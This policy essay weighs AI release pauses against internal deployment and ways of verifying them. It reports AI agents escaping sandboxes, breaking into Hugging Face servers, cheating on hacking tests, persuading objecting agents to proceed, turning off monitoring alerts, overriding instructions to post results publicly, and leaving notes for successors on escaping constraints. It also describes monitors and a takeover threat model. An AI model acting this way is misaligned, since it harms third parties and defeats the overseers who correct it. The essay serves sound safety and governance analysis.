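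On 12 May, attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. Five years of secrecy hadn't protected those hospitals, and the patch had been available for only 59 days, which wasn't long enough for many of them to update their machines.

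The EternalBlue case partly supports withholding, since the exploit apparently stayed scarce for years. But the security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group linked to China was using related NSA tools by March 2016, more than a year before the leak. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them after observing an NSA attack. If so, the agency lost part of its head start by using the tools, without anyone breaking into its systems.

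Restricted AI models have already leaked. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of the company's models. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's systems. Glasswing's hosted access avoids this particular problem because members never receive the weights.

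Restricting a model to hosted access doesn't always prevent unauthorized use. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a small group had used Mythos Preview without permission through an Anthropic vendor's environment, starting the day Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic said it was investigating. The group reportedly used the model but didn't obtain a copy, so Anthropic could in principle cut them off, whereas someone who stole the weights could keep using the model indefinitely.

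Outsiders can't easily judge how well companies protect model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal them, from bribing employees to exploiting unknown software flaws, and concludes that protecting them from the most capable states would take much more investment over the following years. Anthropic introduced stricter security in May 2025 to stop most criminal groups, but did not claim it would stop a state that targeted the company specifically. Companies may have improved their security since then, but attackers also have better tools.

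In 2025, Anthropic limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, among other security measures. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. Copying a file that size at one megabyte per second would take 18 days, which would give the security team a reasonable chance of noticing. An insider with physical access to the storage might get around the limit.

The limit would do little to protect the list of flaws a model has found. Nick Reese of New York University warned in IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers* (2026) that Glasswing was creating a database that states and criminals would want. By November, Anthropic had more than 30,000 possible flaws it had not reported to maintainers. Many are probably duplicates or mistakes, but a thief could copy the whole list in minutes and start using it without a cluster of chips.

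## Does keeping a model inside the company make it safe?

A model can do harm before its release even if nobody steals it. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got out of the systems meant to contain them and broke into another company's servers. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible, so a release pause would not have prevented the break-in.

In January 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing a model just before release does nothing to catch misbehaviour during training or internal use. METR pointed out that society requires people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology to have strong security long before anyone deploys the result. It also objected that a company developing models in secret puts the public at risk without their knowledge or consent.

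### What an internal model can reach

Companies have weaker reasons to put safeguards on a model that only their staff use. Safeguards protect a company's reputation with customers but often make the model less capable, so Stix and colleagues expect some pressure to loosen them for internal use. A company may also use a model internally before its safety training is complete. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* acknowledges that this can be true of models still in development.

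Internal models may also have much broader access. To do AI research, a model needs computing power, the company's code and permission to run experiments. Stix and colleagues thought it might even be able to change the training or oversight of its successors, though in 2025 they had no public evidence of what companies allowed. Some evidence has since appeared. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI employees can connect internal models to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code and company infrastructure, and that OpenAI accepts that this raises the risk. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves) weakened the company's own monitoring while doing two internal coding tasks. OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

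These models already do much of the work on their successors. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code. A model in that position could hide an inconvenient result or steer researchers towards an approach that won't work. It might do so without aiming to cause harm, for instance because oversight was interfering with its task. Small acts of sabotage would be hard to notice because nobody doing research knows the right answer beforehand.

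### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI used ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve hidden text. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to keep it off the internet and away from the other agents. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the incident to "Internal Model 1", a research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and a smaller part to agents running Sol. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the tasks, but the agents rarely gave up. They found a way onto the internet and set up a shared message board, where 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt,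 2026), which summarises an inquiry by METR and the safety group Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved over one week in July.

The agents looked for answers on other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for its internal messaging. Sol agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

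Most of the agents had already obtained the hidden text by cheating. They carried on because they believed the scoring would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so their break-in at another company didn't raise their scores. Some agents objected and a few refused to take part, but others dropped their objections when another agent told them to go ahead.

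OpenAI could have found out much earlier. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May. Later that month, one internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know what those signs meant, so the company repaired the damaged service and resumed testing. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message, and the company linked the two events the next day.

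At the time, OpenAI was monitoring the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most internal coding, but not in these tests. When it later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay probably makes the system look better than it is, since OpenAI had by then studied this incident closely, and a new kind of misbehaviour might take longer to catch.

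### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The new monitoring rules, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), cover all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

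The company also began rewarding models in training for stopping safely when a task is impossible. This addresses the cause more directly, because earlier training had encouraged the opposite. During a run that contributed to Internal Model 1, agents tried more and more elaborate ways of cheating, and the training reinforced this behavior.

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report any of this. According to Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, the incident seemingly would not have to be reported under the California, New York or Illinois laws.

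Anthropic and Meta also reported models escaping their sandboxes in internal tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its own hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

### The halt in September

By 20 September, OpenAI was detecting problems much faster, but it was still slow to stop them. The model that reached a public chatbot that day had been training on a search exercise without internet access. It tested the chatbot with a simple question about France, then sent 18 requests for help with its task. Someone was reviewing an alert within 18 minutes. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an automatic shut-off failed to trigger, so staff had to stop the run by hand.

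OpenAI says the halt that followed lasted from 20 September to 1 October, or 11 days, but at first the company stopped only the affected run. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI halts AI training over rogue agents* reports that OpenAI decided to halt other work with its most capable models hours after a separate disclosure on 25 September, so the wider halt probably lasted about six days.

During the halt, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They succeeded in several ways through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before restarting. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that a lot of web software uses. Brotli's developers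 had corrected the underlying error in February without realising it was a security problem, but had not released the corrected version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). They released it after OpenAI told them about the problem, so the exercise also helped people outside the company.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company monitors every internal deployment that uses tools and no longer relies on sandboxes alone. Over the summer, outside testers found gaps in its internal monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI expects to have to pause again.

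### Why a check at release might come too late

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes a more far-reaching argument in *Beware delaying public deployment*. It concerns models that could do AI research with little human help, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A company uses a model internally, and the model does the research that produces a more capable successor.
2. The internal model's goals determine the successor's goals, including any that its developers never intended.
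3. The company releases the successor. If it has both the desire and the ability to take over, it does. Otherwise it goes to work inside the company and the cycle starts again.

The post argues that a safety test just before release would probably fail to prevent the catastrophe in this story, even though the catastrophe happens after release. A model capable of taking over might also be able to appear safe or outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back. The company would be under pressure to release something so useful before its rivals did. If it held firm, the model might escape or someone might steal it. In *AI 2027*, the group's fictional scenario, a model called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a successor with the wrong goals. Company and government leaders defer to the successor by that December, so it would be years too late to intervene in 2030, when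 one of its descendants kills off humanity.

These steps show that a release check may be useless. To argue that it also does harm, the post relies on the further claim that delaying release keeps outsiders from understanding what is coming, so fewer people can react. It applies similar reasoning to a small group taking power with the model's help, and advises against delaying release unless internal use slows down too. It concedes that release has a serious downside, because other developers can use the model to speed up their own AI research.

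The argument depends on assumptions about both automation and misalignment. The internal model has to do enough of the research to influence its successor's goals, its own goals have to be wrong, it has to pass them on, and the developers have to miss this. If $A$, $M$, $T$ and $U$ stand for these conditions, the chance that all of them hold is

$$P = P(A)\,P(M \mid A)\,P(T \mid A, M)\,P(U \mid A, M, T)$$

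With made-up values of 80%, 30%, 50% and 50%, the result is 6%. Someone who accepted those numbers could think the scenario unlikely and still find the risk intolerable. If earlier monitoring inside the company halved the chance of missing the problem, the result would fall to 3%.

The evidence for automation is fairly strong, though a model that writes most of a company's code does not necessarily decide what the next model will value. The evidence about models' goals is weaker. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were cheating on a test, often quite openly in their written reasoning, and OpenAI's account contains no evidence that they were trying to shape a later model. Stronger evidence comes from a Reuters report, cited by Transformer, that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could get free of the company's constraints. That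 is worrying, but leaving notes gives a model much less influence than controlling how its successor is trained.

One reader of the post asked why it focused on takeover after release, when takeover by an internal model seemed a much greater risk. According to the post, a model would need to be more capable to take over from inside a company than after a typical release. If the reader is right, a check at release is even less useful.

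### The case for using a model internally first

Fewer people can use an internal model, and the company can withdraw it without cutting off customers. The company can also find faults before they affect millions of people. The best example is in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

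OpenAI gave some staff monitored access to a model that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry and could work for long periods without help. They saw behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed. In one exercise, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post its results only to Slack. It also had conflicting instructions to submit results on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour getting past the restrictions, then submitted its results on GitHub.

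OpenAI then paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

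This is good evidence for trying a model on a small scale before releasing it, since customers would otherwise have been the first to encounter these faults. But the episode also shows how internal use can undo a release pause. The model published a result on GitHub that OpenAI meant to keep private. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other researchers had already seen the method, and several later records in that competition credited it.

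Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised OpenAI for taking the model offline and describing the faults candidly, but he objected to treating monitoring as a lasting solution. He argued that gradual deployment can work if a company uses each failure to find the underlying problem, but that a company that only patches the latest symptom is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI's improvements to the model's memory for instructions go somewhat beyond patching, but whether they go far enough will depend on how stronger models behave.

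Testing inside one company also limits who can learn from it. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI celebrated the model's work in mathematics after the GitHub episode, but didn't disclose the episode until at least ten weeks after it happened.

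### Outsiders, insiders and the model itself

How much safety a company gains by keeping a model inside depends on whom, or what, it is guarding against:

| Risk | In favour of keeping the model inside | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | Customers can't ask the model to help with an attack | Someone may steal it, and a later release may be a bigger jump |
| Misuse by insiders | Few people have access, and the company knows who they are | They may have weaker safeguards and more powerful tools |
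| Loss of control | Fewer copies run, and the company can stop them all | The model may have broad access and help build its successor |

The strongest case for withholding a model is that it keeps outsiders from misusing it. Even the AI Futures post says the best protection from misuse might be to keep public models well behind internal ones, so that defenders always have the advantage, though it says this would be expensive and take a lot of discipline. The post also describes the risk of catastrophe from models at the level of Mythos as quite low, and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. Someone who takes the danger of hacking more seriously, as Anthropic did, will value the delay more.

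Misuse by employees is probably much less likely than misuse by customers, but the worst case is more serious, and a release pause does not protect against it. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would use a model for a serious attack. Among 100 million customers there would be 1,000 such people, while among 5,000 employees the expected number is 0.05. But hostile governments look for the few employees with the best access, and those employees may be using a version that refuses nothing. Stix and colleagues describe an insider who tampers with a training run so that each new generation of models stays loyal to that person, which a customer could not do.

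Loss of control depends less on how many people use a model than on how many copies are running and what systems they can access. No employee told the 1,200 agents to attack Hugging Face in July. In Transformer, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new aeroplane crashing onto bystanders during a test flight. Releasing a model adds far more copies and systems they can affect, so internal use should be safer than release if the safeguards are the same.

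In July, however, OpenAI's customers had much stronger safeguards than its own testers did. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model would try to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. A company can't apply every customer safeguard to a hacking test, because testers learn little about a model's skill if it refuses to hack. That doesn't justify weaker safeguards when staff use the model for ordinary programming or research, which is most of what would continue during a release pause.

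## Could outsiders check that the split is being kept?

The public learned how weakly OpenAI had guarded its hacking tests after its agents broke into another company. A government or rival that had agreed to a release pause would want a way of checking on developers that didn't depend on an accident. It would need to confirm three claims:

1. No developer has released a model that the pause covers.
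2. No developer has privately shown outsiders a covered capability or supplied them with it.
3. Every developer's internal stockpile is within agreed limits.

A release pause permits training and internal use, so it doesn't need a limit on stockpiled capabilities. But some parties would probably ask for one to protect against breakout, in which a party suddenly leaves the agreement to exploit capabilities it built up while the agreement held. Anthropic had a similar worry in June, when it proposed finding a way to pause development. It wanted companies to be able to verify that their rivals had slowed down, so that nobody could use the slowdown to "jump ahead in secret", according to WTOP News' *Anthropic urges a way to pause AI development* (2026).

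### Seeing a release and knowing whether it counts

A company can't sell a model to millions of people in secret. A forbidden release would probably become known within hours, and so would a published demonstration.

Outsiders would find much less evidence of private supply. A company could give a foreign ministry a password, demonstrate hacking to an investor in a meeting room, or hand over the weights on a drive. When a small group got into Mythos Preview without permission in April, the public found out from Bloomberg. The stockpile is just as hard to see because it consists of files, such as a list of software flaws, that satellite photographs of a data centre wouldn't show.

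Even the ban on release requires testing inside companies, because somebody has to decide which models it covers. Suppose an agreement covers any model that scores above 65% on the CyScenarioBench hacking test. The pause would cover Opus 5.5, which is on general sale and scored 67.6% without its safeguards, but not the restricted Mythos 5.1, which scored 61.7%. An outsider who tested Opus 5.5 as an ordinary customer would probably record a much lower score because of the safeguards. Testers therefore need the version without safeguards, which only the developer can provide.

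The tester also has to know that the model being tested is the one being sold, and that neither the company nor the model hid any of the model's abilities. If a company distils a covered model into a smaller one, the smaller model may or may not inherit the dangerous skill, so it needs its own test.

### The nuclear test bans

During the Cold War, the nuclear powers agreed to stop some tests while they went on making weapons. In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested bombs in the open air, and the fallout spread around the world. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and concluded that 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships could monitor a ban. The three countries stopped testing that autumn and began negotiating a treaty. They did not build the network or admit inspectors, so each relied on its own instruments and the others' word.

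The moratorium lasted almost three years. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and two days later it exploded a bomb. It carried out 59 tests that year, including the largest man-made explosion ever. The United States resumed testing underground two weeks after the Soviet Union did. President Kennedy later said that the Soviet government had been preparing in secret while its diplomats negotiated. The instruments could detect explosions but not preparations for a test.

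Negotiators then got stuck on underground tests, which can look like small earthquakes on a seismometer. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections of suspicious sites a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. So the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the two countries and Britain signed in August 1963, left out underground tests and banned only those in the air, in space and under water. Each side could watch for those without entering the other's territory. Aircraft collected radioactive dust, underwater microphones picked up explosions at sea, and in October the United States launched its first satellites for spotting nuclear tests.

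The treaty did not limit the production of weapons, and neither had the moratorium:

| Year | American tests | Soviet tests | American warheads | Soviet warheads (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 7,300 | 900 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 25,500 | 3,300 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 | 29,500 | 5,200 |
| 1970 | 39 | 16 | 26,000 | 11,600 |

The American stockpile more than doubled in two years without any tests. After 1963 both countries moved their testing underground, and about two-thirds of all their tests came after the treaty. The treaty did reduce fallout, because the three signatories stopped testing in the air. France and China, which had not signed, continued atmospheric tests for years.

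A release pause similarly restricts what outsiders can see. It might protect people from misuse, as the treaty protected them from fallout, while developers continued to compete in private.

The comparison with nuclear testing fails because tests of AI capabilities are harder to detect. An underground explosion shakes the ground, so the United States and the Soviet Union could each count many of the other's tests and estimate their size. By 1974 this worked well enough for them to agree on a limit of 150 kilotons for underground tests. An AI company can test whether its model can break into a network without producing any distinctive physical sign outside the building. The data centre draws power and gives off heat during the test, but it also does so when the model is doing ordinary work, such as writing accounting software.

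The two kinds of test also matter differently to development. Weapon designers needed explosions to be confident in a new design, so losing some kinds of explosion hindered them a little. AI developers can run their tests internally as often as they like, so they lose very little that they need in a release pause, apart from what they would have learned from customers.

### What rivals lose when nobody demonstrates anything

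Scientists could work out parts of a rival country's bomb design by analysing the fallout from its nuclear tests. Without such information, governments sometimes guessed badly. In the late 1950s many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and some forecasts put the number of its missiles in the hundreds. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed the launch sites, American intelligence put the number of launchers at 10 to 25.

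AI companies judge one another by their products and published scores. If a strict release pause removed both, companies would have to rely on leaks, job adverts and estimates of how many chips a rival had bought. A company that overestimated its rivals might rush its own work, while one that underestimated them might relax, which could be good for safety until it discovered its mistake. It is hard to say which error would be more common, but the missile example suggests that people quite easily assume the worst when they lack information.

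On 5 November, METR published a study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which gives some evidence of how much outsiders miss. METR had seen test scores for unreleased models, and it estimated that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have argued that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

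Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The difference is small compared with the margin of error, so the public wasn't badly misled in this case. But under a long release pause, the models on sale would fall further behind the unreleased ones, and outsiders would learn less from their scores every month.

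Publishing an inspector's findings can defeat the purpose of keeping results secret. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that the company removed material from METR's report because it was commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. An inspector could avoid this by telling the parties only whether a company was within its limits. That would reassure them if they trusted the inspector, but it would do little to correct a rival's overestimate of the company's strength.

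### Following the chips

Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. This is the closest thing AI has to the traces of a nuclear test. The most detailed plan for using it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence before it is safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. It works roughly as follows:

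1. Governments find the existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, intelligence work and inspections at short notice. They also track new chips from the factory.
2. Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
3. Inspectors in those facilities check whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. At first they need continuing physical access, and tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some visits.
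4. The agreement forbids training runs of more than $10^{24}$ calculations. Runs of between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones need neither.

The cap of 16 chips makes sense when we work out how long someone with a hidden cluster would need. If each chip manages about $5 \times 10^{14}$ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would reach the forbidden level after

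$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 5 \times 10^{14}} \approx 1.25 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about four years. They would reach the lower threshold in two weeks. So the cap is a serious obstacle to secret training at the forbidden scale, though not to training at the scale that merely needs approval.

The obstacle shrinks as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After four years, a run of about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ calculations could match one of $10^{24}$ today, and the hidden cluster could finish it in under three weeks. Their draft therefore also restricts research on better algorithms. They would enforce this through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers, which would be easier because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. A release pause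 would let this research continue, so any limit based on computing would weaken with time.

The draft is nearly the opposite of a release pause. It stops large-scale training but lets people keep using today's models, so an inspector who discovers a large training run has found a violation. Under a release pause, a company may both train and run models, so the inspector would have to find out which model was running and who was reading its answers.

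Outsiders could check some of this in principle. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit described a method in which chips occasionally save a short fingerprint of the weights they are working on. The developer gives inspectors a record of its training run, and the inspectors repeat small parts of the run to check that the record is genuine and that the fingerprints match it. A fingerprint that matches no declared run suggests a hidden one. Inspectors might use a similar record to recognise a covered model wherever it was running, but they still couldn't tell from the chip whether the person using the model was an employee or a favoured customer.

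Scher and colleagues say that controls on running trained models would require more invasive measures than their draft contains. They want to stop before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, but for hacking, at least, that point had passed by autumn 2026.

Chip checks are most useful for verifying a limit on the stockpile, if the parties define it by the size of training runs. They would miss improvements that need little computing, and they can't count unreported software flaws or unpublished proofs. According to Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed adding a public database where developers would have to post information about training runs in real time. This would show when a company was adding to its stockpile, but someone would still have to check the data centres for unposted runs.

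### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised in September to let embedded evaluators into Anthropic. These are independent testers who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Amodei called embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about the pace of development, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike those supervisors, who have legal powers, evaluators so far have only a contract with the company.

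In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the outside group METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot at OpenAI that began in July had tighter terms. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and both were accompanied on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and CNA reports that the two groups couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

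Anthropic went further in October by giving six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to what METR publishes but can't veto its findings, and METR can dispute redactions publicly.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. The arrangements at the two companies differ a lot:

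| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
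| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A broader check of OpenAI's monitoring is not yet settled |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about models that stay inside |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

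Mowshowitz welcomes the work but points out that these evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, can talk to only some employees, and stay for a short time. None of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This last omission is the most serious for a release pause, because an evaluator could learn a great deal about how a model behaves and still not know whether the company had let someone else use it. In his reply to Amodei's second essay, Mowshowitz concludes that both companies have fallen short of employee-like access, partly because they have intellectual property to hide.

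OpenAI presents its agreements as support for commitments it made under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Leading AI companies agreed to independent assessments under that accord, but they still choose their evaluators. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that no one should assess a laboratory with which they have other significant business. METR accepts no payment, though companies give it free use of their models.

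METR's study of Anthropic's progress gives the best idea of what an outsider could learn about a stockpile. The study was separate from the embedded programme and ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR saw internal test scores, staff surveys and figures on computing, and interviewed about 15 people. Besides Model 2, it learned of two newer unreleased models, codenamed Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

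If a company cooperates, an outside group can find out which models it is holding and roughly how good they are. The public can check much less. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Infobae, METR admitted that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

This might be enough for a voluntary pause among American companies that all trust METR. It would be less convincing to the Chinese government, which has little reason to trust a Californian non-profit about what Anthropic is holding. MIRI's draft deals with this by letting the United States and China each gather their own evidence. That would mean admitting a rival's inspectors to the places that hold the most valuable secrets, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the costs of their plan.

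### What each tool can test

| Tool | No release of covered models | No private showing or supply | Stockpile within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying and testing models on sale | Yes, once somebody has decided which models count | No | No |
| Tracking chips and checking their use | Adds little | Might reveal a copy running at an undeclared site | Partly, through the size of training runs |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, by testing models without safeguards | Partly, if they can see who has access | Partly, if they can see every model |
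| Whistleblowers | Could reveal a rigged test | Yes, if someone who knows comes forward | Yes, on the same condition |
| Incident reports | Adds little | Only if something goes wrong | Sometimes reveal an unknown model |

The entry for evaluators and private supply depends on what counts as customer data at Anthropic, which nobody has published. METR can't see that data. If it includes only what customers type, METR could still check the list of accounts for any that shouldn't be there. If it also includes the accounts themselves, METR can't check private supply this way. Privacy is a good reason to withhold customers' conversations, but a much weaker reason to hide which organisations can use a restricted model.

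Incident reports help outsiders mostly by chance, as when OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in revealed a research model that the company had never meant to release. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. A regulator who received a report on each incident could learn a lot about what a company was running. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei wants a law that would make companies report serious incidents publicly and assess risks before they use a model internally. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents to each other, which Amodei welcomed. None of these measures would catch a company that deliberately broke the pause and had no incidents.

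Anthropic's delay to its next training run shows how little outsiders can confirm. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research and so is exempt from its 14-day wait. The article's writer still believes that Anthropic did move something, because the prospectus for its share sale mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Securities law could support a release pause in the same way if listed companies had to describe their compliance to investors, though somebody would still have to discover any false statements.

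Often that has to be an employee. Western governments learned how large the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme was mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected in 1989, 14 years after the treaty banning such weapons came into force. AI companies would be difficult places to keep a big secret too, but the chance of exposure depends heavily on how many people know. If each of $n$ people has an independent chance $p$ of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one does is

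$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 2% chance of revealing it, independently of the others. The 2% is a made-up figure, but with it, a hidden training run that 50 people know about has a 64% chance of being revealed, compared with 10% for a private demonstration that five people know about.

Protecting whistleblowers is one way to raise $p$. Whistleblower laws usually cover reports of danger or lawbreaking, and a breach of a voluntary pause might be neither, so an agreement would need to protect reports of a breach explicitly. Recent events at OpenAI may have lowered $p$. The company dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Mowshowitz doesn't settle whether the dismissals were justified, but he expects them to make other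 employees more careful about what they tell evaluators. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI that week for small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already promised access.

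## Would the arrangement last?

Even if every developer could see that its rivals were keeping to a release pause, one might still end it. Its decision would depend on what it could gain by releasing first and what it would lose once the others followed. Game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides a simple way to compare the two.

### A game of holding and releasing

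Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a dangerous model, and every few months each one chooses to hold its model back or release it. The payoffs here are illustrative:

| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
| **A releases** | A gets 5, B gets 1 | 2 each |

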